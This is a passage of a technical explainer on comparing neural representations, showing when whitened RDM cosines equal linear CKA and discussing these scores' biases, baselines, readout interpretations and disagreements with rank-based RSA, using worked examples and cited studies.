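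Both the WUC and debiased CKA are biased estimates of CKA, despite their names. The WUC uses unbiased distance estimates, but its denominator squares them, and squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average. This lowers the WUC by the same factor for every model compared with the same data, so it does not affect which model scores highest. Debiased CKA divides by the square root of estimated quantities, and Chun and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their own ratio slightly biased.

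The squared distance between centred Gram matrices avoids the ratio. Xiong and colleagues worked out how many times each input must be presented to estimate this distance without bias when noise, conditions and neurons all contribute error. If the noise is independent across neurons, one presentation is enough, because the estimator already omits products of a neuron with itself. If neurons share noise, as they often do in the brain, two presentations are necessary and sufficient. Some large recordings have only one presentation per image. Xiong and colleagues expect the estimate to be biased there, though the bias may be negligible if the shared noise is weak.

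Repeating the measurements does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that products between repeats recover the noise-free Gram matrix on average, but only for the recorded units and the inputs shown. If electrodes pick up one kind of neuron disproportionately often, more recordings made the same way will make the score converge to its value for a representation that overweights that kind.

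## What does the equality tell us about comparing neural networks, and what does it not?

When the conditions of the equality hold, the whitened cosine and linear CKA give the same number, so a researcher who compares two network layers with one and confirms the result with the other learns only that the code works. Any property proved for one score, including a weakness, also holds for the other. But the equality does not extend to rank correlations, and it does not show that CKA is the best score for networks without noise or that a high score is evidence that two networks do the same thing.

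### What both scores ignore

Neither score changes if you shift, rotate or mirror a system's activity patterns, or multiply them all by the same constant. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score for neural networks should ignore these changes. The order of a layer's units is arbitrary, and networks that start from rotationally symmetric random weights learn the same way after a rotation.

They also argue that a score should change under some invertible linear transformations, because the relative strength of different directions of variation is informative. When they trained the same architecture from two random starting points, the two strongest directions in an intermediate layer were similar in both networks.

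Yet the next layer's weights can compensate for changes in relative strength. Transforming one layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units of equal strength. Multiplying one unit's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's behaviour, but the linear CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.714. *Contravariance Theory* likewise finds that RSA and CKA are sensitive to factors that don't matter for the task.

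Rank correlations between Euclidean RDMs share some of these limits. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that Spearman's correlation between such RDMs depends only on the two systems' Gram matrices, as CKA does. Neither score can detect differences between networks that leave these matrices unchanged, so even a rank correlation does not provide fully independent support for a CKA result.

### How one direction or one condition can decide the score

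Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA in terms of the directions along which each system varies. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the strength of the i-th direction in system X (an eigenvalue of its centred Gram matrix) and $\mathbf u_X^i$ the profile of that direction across the conditions. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,(\mathbf u_X^i\cdot\mathbf u_Y^j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

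Linear CKA weights each match between two directions by the product of their variances. Suppose two systems share one direction with variance 10, and each also has nine directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other system. The shared direction accounts for 53% of each system's variance, but linear CKA is 100/109 = 0.917. If the systems instead share the nine low-variance directions and differ in the high-variance one, CKA is 9/109 = 0.083.

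The whitened cosine gives the same two values. Whitening an RDM corrects for correlated errors between distances, but it does not make the directions of the activity patterns equally strong.

Other scores weight the directions less steeply. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) compares CKA with normalised Bures similarity, the cosine between two tables of patterns after the best rotation of one onto the other. The two scores can differ by a factor of two or three. In the examples above, Bures similarity is 0.526 when the systems share the strong direction and 0.474 when they share the nine weak ones.

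A single unusual condition can create a dominant direction. If 101 conditions are all about equally far apart, and one of them gets an extra channel that responds only to it and puts it ten times as far from the others, the linear CKA between the system before and after this change is 0.15, although the geometry of the other 100 conditions has not changed. Spearman's correlation would be about 0.96 if the moved condition's distances were originally spread evenly through the ranking, because only 100 of the 5,050 distances move to the top. The CKA between two otherwise unrelated systems approaches 1 as both place the same condition farther from the rest.

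Davari and colleagues brought this kind of problem to wide attention in 2022. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) summarises their finding that one can change CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

Noise in extra units can have the same effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses two representations that are identical except that one also contains irrelevant noise. As the noise grows, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/K}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the noise-free representation and $K$ is the number of conditions. With 3 dimensions and 300 conditions, that is 0.1.

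Emphasizing large distances can also hide structure among close neighbours. *The Confidence Score* (2026) notes that when CKA is used to choose kernels for classification, it favours kernels that make all members of a class similar and can neglect local structure. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that CKA and related measures are poorly suited to representations on highly curved surfaces.

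### What a score of zero means

Three conditions are enough to show how differently the scores treat unrelated systems. Suppose that system U has one channel with the values 1, −1 and 0, and system Q has one channel with the values 1, 1 and −2. Their squared distances are:

| Pair of conditions | 12 | 13 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System U | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| System Q | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The pair furthest apart in U is the only pair that coincides in Q. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the RDMs are therefore both −1. The ordinary cosine is 18/54 = 1/3. The whitened cosine and linear CKA are both 0, because the channels are uncorrelated: 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 0.

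The three results differ because each measure weights the same two contributions differently. The mean distances, 2 in U and 6 in Q, contribute 36 to the sum of products, and the deviations from the means contribute −18. The Pearson correlation uses only the deviations, and the ordinary cosine adds the two contributions. With three conditions, whitening divides the contribution of the means by 6 and that of the deviations by 3, which gives 6 − 6 = 0.

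This example contradicts a statement by Diedrichsen and colleagues, who write that the whitened unbiased cosine (WUC) must exceed zero whenever the data separate some pair of conditions and the model gives that pair a positive distance. If U is the true geometry and Q is the model, the model predicts a distance of 9 for two pairs that the data separate, but the WUC is 0 without noise, and its expected numerator is 0 with noise.

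They give a zero only if the model predicts zero distance for every pair that the data separate, which no useful model can do. Suppose the data separate condition 3 from conditions 1 and 2. The model must then give condition 3 the same pattern as conditions 1 and 2, so it cannot separate 1 from 2 either. The same argument works for any number of conditions, so the model must give them all the same pattern, and the cosine is then undefined.

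They also write, correctly, that a zero means the activity patterns cannot be predicted linearly from the model's features. Knowing a condition's value in Q does not help a linear equation predict its value in U.

The disputed statement holds for models that vary along all K − 1 dimensions that K conditions allow, because such a model must share some direction with any data. Network layers with more units than images often have this property. A zero is therefore possible mainly for simple models with few features, such as category models.

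A value of zero also does not rule out a nonlinear relationship, since the values of U completely determine those of Q. Chun and colleagues show that even perfectly aligned systems can produce a debiased CKA near zero if an experiment samples both stimuli and neurons.

A score of 1 is easier to interpret, because linear CKA is 1 only if the two centred Gram matrices are proportional. The two arrangements of points then match after a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a uniform rescaling.

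### Why many scores lie close to 1

Because whitened cosines are often close to 1, Diedrichsen and colleagues compare each model with an equal-distance baseline. The equality with CKA gives a simple formula for this baseline when there is no noise:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\text{equal distances})=\sqrt{\frac{R_X}{K-1}},\qquad R_X=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_X^i\right)^2}{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}$$

$R_X$ is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions a system uses. It is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and K − 1 when the variation is spread equally across all possible directions. System X, the line with four conditions, has a baseline of √(1/3) = 0.577. A system whose participation ratio is 81% of the maximum has a baseline of 0.9.

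Two systems that both resemble the equal-distance model must also resemble each other. If both have a baseline of 0.9, their CKA cannot be below 0.62, whatever they represent. A CKA of 0.7 would therefore be a poor result for two systems that use most of the available dimensions, but possibly a good one for two that use few.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that adding channels to systems while keeping the number of conditions fixed can drive estimated CKA towards 1, regardless of the systems' true alignment. It proposes a different baseline, obtained by shuffling the conditions of one system.

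The mean CKA over all possible shuffles is the product of the two systems' equal-distance baselines. For the line X and the pair of categories Y, it is 0.577 × 0.577 = 1/3, well below their actual CKA of 0.800. But with only four conditions, a high score can easily arise by chance. A third of all possible orders of the conditions give a CKA of 0.800 or more, so this score would be no evidence that the two systems are related.

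The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the data's distances are those of the category model Y with 2 added to each, giving (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2). Y then has a CKA of 0.816 with the data, which is higher than the mean of 0.544 after shuffling but lower than the equal-distance model's 0.943.

The comparison with shuffled data shows that Y assigns the conditions to categories better than chance, but the comparison with the equal-distance model shows that Y greatly exaggerates the difference between within-category and between-category distances. A model that scores below the equal-distance baseline may therefore still describe real structure.

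Xiong and colleagues object that a zero point estimated by shuffling does not account for biased sampling of stimuli or neurons. It shows what unrelated systems would score in the same experiment, but not how far the estimated score for related systems is from the true score.

Researchers can also build baselines from control networks. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech, including trained models, untrained networks and simple acoustic measures, with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. They used Spearman's correlation, and these are the median scores for some of the groups:

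| Representation | Median Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.900 |
| Spectral features that involve no learning | 0.854 |
| Untrained networks with the same architectures | 0.502 |
| A model trained on images | 0.330 |

Simple spectral features achieve most of the 0.900, and an untrained network reaches more than half of it. Without these controls, 0.900 would look like a success for pre-training.

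### Average agreement between linear readouts

CKA can also be interpreted in terms of linear readouts, without reference to distances or noise (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*). A linear readout is a weighted sum of a system's channels, with weights chosen to approximate a target value for each condition, such as the size of the object in each image.

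Let $\mathbf z$ be the list of K target values. With centred activity patterns $\mathbf H\mathbf B_X$, the weights $\mathbf w$ maximise

$$\frac1K\,\mathbf z^\top\mathbf H\mathbf B_X\mathbf w-\frac b2\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards a readout that points in the same direction as the target, and the second penalises large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. The best readout is $\mathbf G_X\mathbf z/(bK)$, where $\mathbf G_X$ is the centred Gram matrix. For system Y, the best readout of the same target is $\mathbf G_Y\mathbf z/(bK)$. The dot product of the two readouts measures their agreement on this target.

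If the targets are random, with values that have equal variance and are uncorrelated across conditions, the average agreement between the two systems' readouts is proportional to the sum of the elementwise products of their Gram matrices, which is the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing the average agreement by the geometric mean of the two systems' average agreements with themselves gives CKA. A CKA of 0.8 means that the average agreement between the systems is 80% of the largest value possible given those self-agreements.

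The average can hide targets on which the systems disagree. Harvey and colleagues show how to find the best and worst cases. If we leave out the constant $(bK)^2$, the agreement for X and Y ranges from −0.24 to 4.24 over all targets of length 1, with a mean of 1. So for at least one target, the two readouts point in somewhat opposite directions, although CKA is 0.800.

This interpretation has limited application to real tasks, partly because it assumes that targets are uncorrelated across conditions. Under this assumption, two nearly identical photographs are as likely to have very different targets as two unrelated ones, whereas in most real tasks similar images need similar responses. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula that allows correlated targets, but it no longer gives ordinary CKA.

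The second is the penalty. The version that leads to CKA penalises only large weights, so a direction with ten times the variance produces a readout ten times as strong. This is why high-variance directions influence the score so much. Ridge regression, a standard decoding method, also penalises the size of the readout, so it tries to match the target values. With the same derivation, penalising only the size of the readout leads to a summary of canonical correlation analysis, in which all directions count equally.

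### Why a high score does not mean the same function

The readout interpretation gives some reason to expect that geometry and function are related. Later layers often apply linear operations to earlier ones, so the next layer can easily use information that a linear readout can decode. But Harvey and colleagues say that similar geometry potentially implies "not very much" about function.

A high CKA does not guarantee that two networks can solve the same tasks. The two systems with one strong shared direction have a CKA of 0.917, but each also has nine weaker directions that the other lacks. A linear readout can therefore decode nine independent targets from the first system that it cannot decode from the second.

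Low scores are no more reliable as evidence that two networks compute different functions. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks with different architectures solved the same task through similar dynamics but had different representational geometries. They also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who showed that geometry can depend on incidental factors such as the order in which a network learned several tasks.

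A stronger claim about function requires testing function, for example by changing the representation and measuring the effect on behaviour. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, Ding and colleagues (2021) altered representations in ways known to change what a network computes and found that similarity measures differed in whether they detected the change.

### What whitening means when there is no noise

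For brain data, the argument for whitening is statistical, because $\mathbf V$ describes the effect of measurement noise. When two networks always return the same activations for the same input, there is no measurement noise for $\mathbf V$ to correct.

A researcher can still compute the whitened cosine, but $\mathbf V$ is then only a choice of weights, which favours the fine pattern of distances over their mean. The researcher could justify these weights by arguing that centred dot products are the natural thing to compare, or that average agreement over random targets is what matters. The simulations in which whitening improved the choice between models of noisy brain data do not justify using the weights here.

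Comparisons between networks are still uncertain because the inputs are usually a sample from a larger set, and because retraining the same architecture from different random weights gives a different network. Neither source of variation necessarily has the covariance structure $\mathbf V$, which comes from independent noise in the measured patterns. To find statistically efficient weights for these comparisons, a researcher would have to find out how RDMs vary across input samples or training runs.

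The equality lets researchers in each field use methods from the other. Williams points out that Cortes and colleagues derived limits on the error of CKA for a given number of inputs, and that these also apply to RSA with double-centred squared Euclidean RDMs. Researchers who use CKA can likewise adopt the statistical methods that neuroscientists developed for RSA.

Xiong and colleagues provide a recent example for centred kernel distance, the unnormalised distance between centred Gram matrices. If an experiment samples K inputs and $P_X$ and $P_Y$ neurons, let $\epsilon=1/K+1/P_X+1/P_Y$. For their estimate of the squared distance, $\mathrm{CKD}^2$, they prove that

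$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}^2\big)<C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2\right)$$

where C depends on how extreme the neural responses can be. Because $\epsilon$ is a sum, increasing only one of the three numbers soon stops helping. With 92 images and 200 neurons in each system, $\epsilon$ is 0.021. Ten times as many neurons would lower it to 0.012, ten times as many images to 0.011, and both together to 0.002.

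To estimate the uncertainty, Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs and neurons at the same time. This bootstrap becomes unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it would be if two systems had the same geometry. To test whether they do, Xiong and colleagues suggest alternatives such as a permutation test.

### Published rank correlations are not CKA scores

We cannot use the equality to convert older RSA results into CKA. A typical study might compute correlation distances and compare the resulting matrices by Spearman's correlation. Comparing them by whitened cosine would give the linear CKA of standardised patterns, but Spearman's correlation ranks the distances and subtracts the mean rank, so the equality no longer holds. Computing the CKA requires the original activations or distances, not just the published rank correlation.

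The two scores can also rank the same models differently. Suppose the reference is the line X and one candidate is the pair of categories Y. The other candidate has the same distances as X with 1,000 added to each, so its four conditions are almost equally far apart.

| Candidate | Spearman with X | Linear CKA with X |
|---|---|---|
| Categories (Y) | 0.671 | 0.800 |
| X with 1,000 added to every squared distance | 1.000 | 0.581 |

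Spearman's correlation is higher for the second candidate, which preserves the order of the distances perfectly. Linear CKA is higher for Y because the line has almost disappeared from the second candidate's geometry.

Limited evidence from real systems suggests that such disagreements are common. *Contravariance Theory* cites a 2024 comparison in which RSA and CKA scores had a correlation of 0.64 across a collection of models. If the two scores were jointly normally distributed, this correlation would mean that they ranked about 28% of model pairs in opposite orders. A third measure, based on ridge regression, had a correlation of 0.73 with RSA and 0.67 with CKA.

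*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reports RSA and CKA side by side for five visual areas of the mouse brain. In one of its two sets of results, the scores are:

| Visual area | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
| Posteromedial | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.01 |
| Anteromedial | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.01 |
| Rostrolateral | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.03 |
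| Lateral | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.89 ± 0.03 |

The lateral area ranks last under RSA but above the anteromedial area under CKA. In the other set of results, the rostrolateral area ranks last under RSA (0.77) but ties for second under CKA (0.91). These reversals are small compared with the reported uncertainties, so they are weak evidence that the order really differs. The difference in spread is clearer, since the RSA scores in the table span 0.15 and the CKA scores only 0.05.

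Other studies find that the choice of score matters little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated an analysis of scene perception with Spearman's correlation instead of Pearson's. The results for different parts of the cortex correlated at 0.99 between the two versions, so ranking made almost no difference there. But both scores subtract the mean distance and CKA keeps it, so this result does not show that either score would agree with CKA.

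Khaous and Wisniewski's study of speech used Spearman's correlation, linear CKA and a measure based on the best rotation between systems. Pre-trained models matched the vowel geometry better than simple spectral features did on all three measures. The advantage was also similar in size across the measures when expressed relative to the gap between an untrained network and a perfect match.

The choice of conditions mattered much more. The advantage of pre-training was 0.0545 in Spearman's correlation, but choosing a different set of vowel categories of the same size changed it by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of categories from 5 to 28 changed it by only 0.005. No choice of comparator can correct for this, because the researcher selects the conditions before computing either matrix. Agreement between several scores on one set of images or sounds is therefore weak evidence that the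 result would hold for another set.

Even the name CKA refers to several different scores. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined the code from five publications and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA they found. The versions differed in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC (the numerator of CKA) and whether the final score was converted to an angle.

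Cloos and colleagues then applied the versions to 100 pairs of artificial data sets, each a random data set and a copy with added noise. The scores differed widely, and no simple rescaling could convert one version into another. The estimator alone can also change the score for the line X and the categories Y. Their linear CKA is 0.800 with the original estimator, 0.971 with the debiased one, and 0.827 with a third that uses only the off-diagonal entries of the centred Gram matrices. Only the value from the original estimator equals the whitened cosine of ordinary distances.

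### Should RDMs be centred?

Double centring turns the ordinary cosine between squared Euclidean RDMs into linear CKA, which raises the question of whether everyone who uses RSA should centre their RDMs. Centring here means double centring, which keeps the mean distance, and not the mean subtraction that gives the Pearson correlation.

Williams argues for double centring on the grounds that the ordinary cosine cannot fall below 1/3 with three conditions. This argument is weaker in larger experiments because the lower limit falls as the number of conditions grows. With four conditions, the limit is at most 0.258, the cosine for two systems with the values (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0).

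Centring also doesn't make a score of 0 possible for every system. If there are only three conditions and they form an equilateral triangle in one system, that system's CKA with any other system is at least 0.707. A score of 0.707 would then be the worst possible result, although it looks fairly good on a scale from 0 to 1. Interpreting low scores therefore still requires a baseline, even after centring the RDMs.

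An older argument for centring comes from machine learning. *The Confidence Score* recounts that kernel alignment originally compared uncentred matrices and was sensitive to the mean of the kernel, and that CKA removed the mean to fix this. The argument does not apply to RDMs, because distances do not depend on the origin.

The argument against centring is that it changes what counts as similar, giving less weight to the mean distance and more to the fine pattern of distances than the ordinary cosine does. This usually helps with noisy data, but using it on exact network activations requires a justification. A researcher who wants to know whether two layers separate the same pairs of inputs by proportional amounts may prefer the ordinary cosine, which compares those distances directly and weights them equally.

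U and Q show that the disagreement is partly about what "unrelated" should mean. If the question is what a linear readout can decode, the two systems are unrelated and 0 is the right score, because nothing a linear readout can decode from one can be decoded that way from the other. But they are opposites in which conditions they place close together, so −1 describes them better for someone who cares about that.
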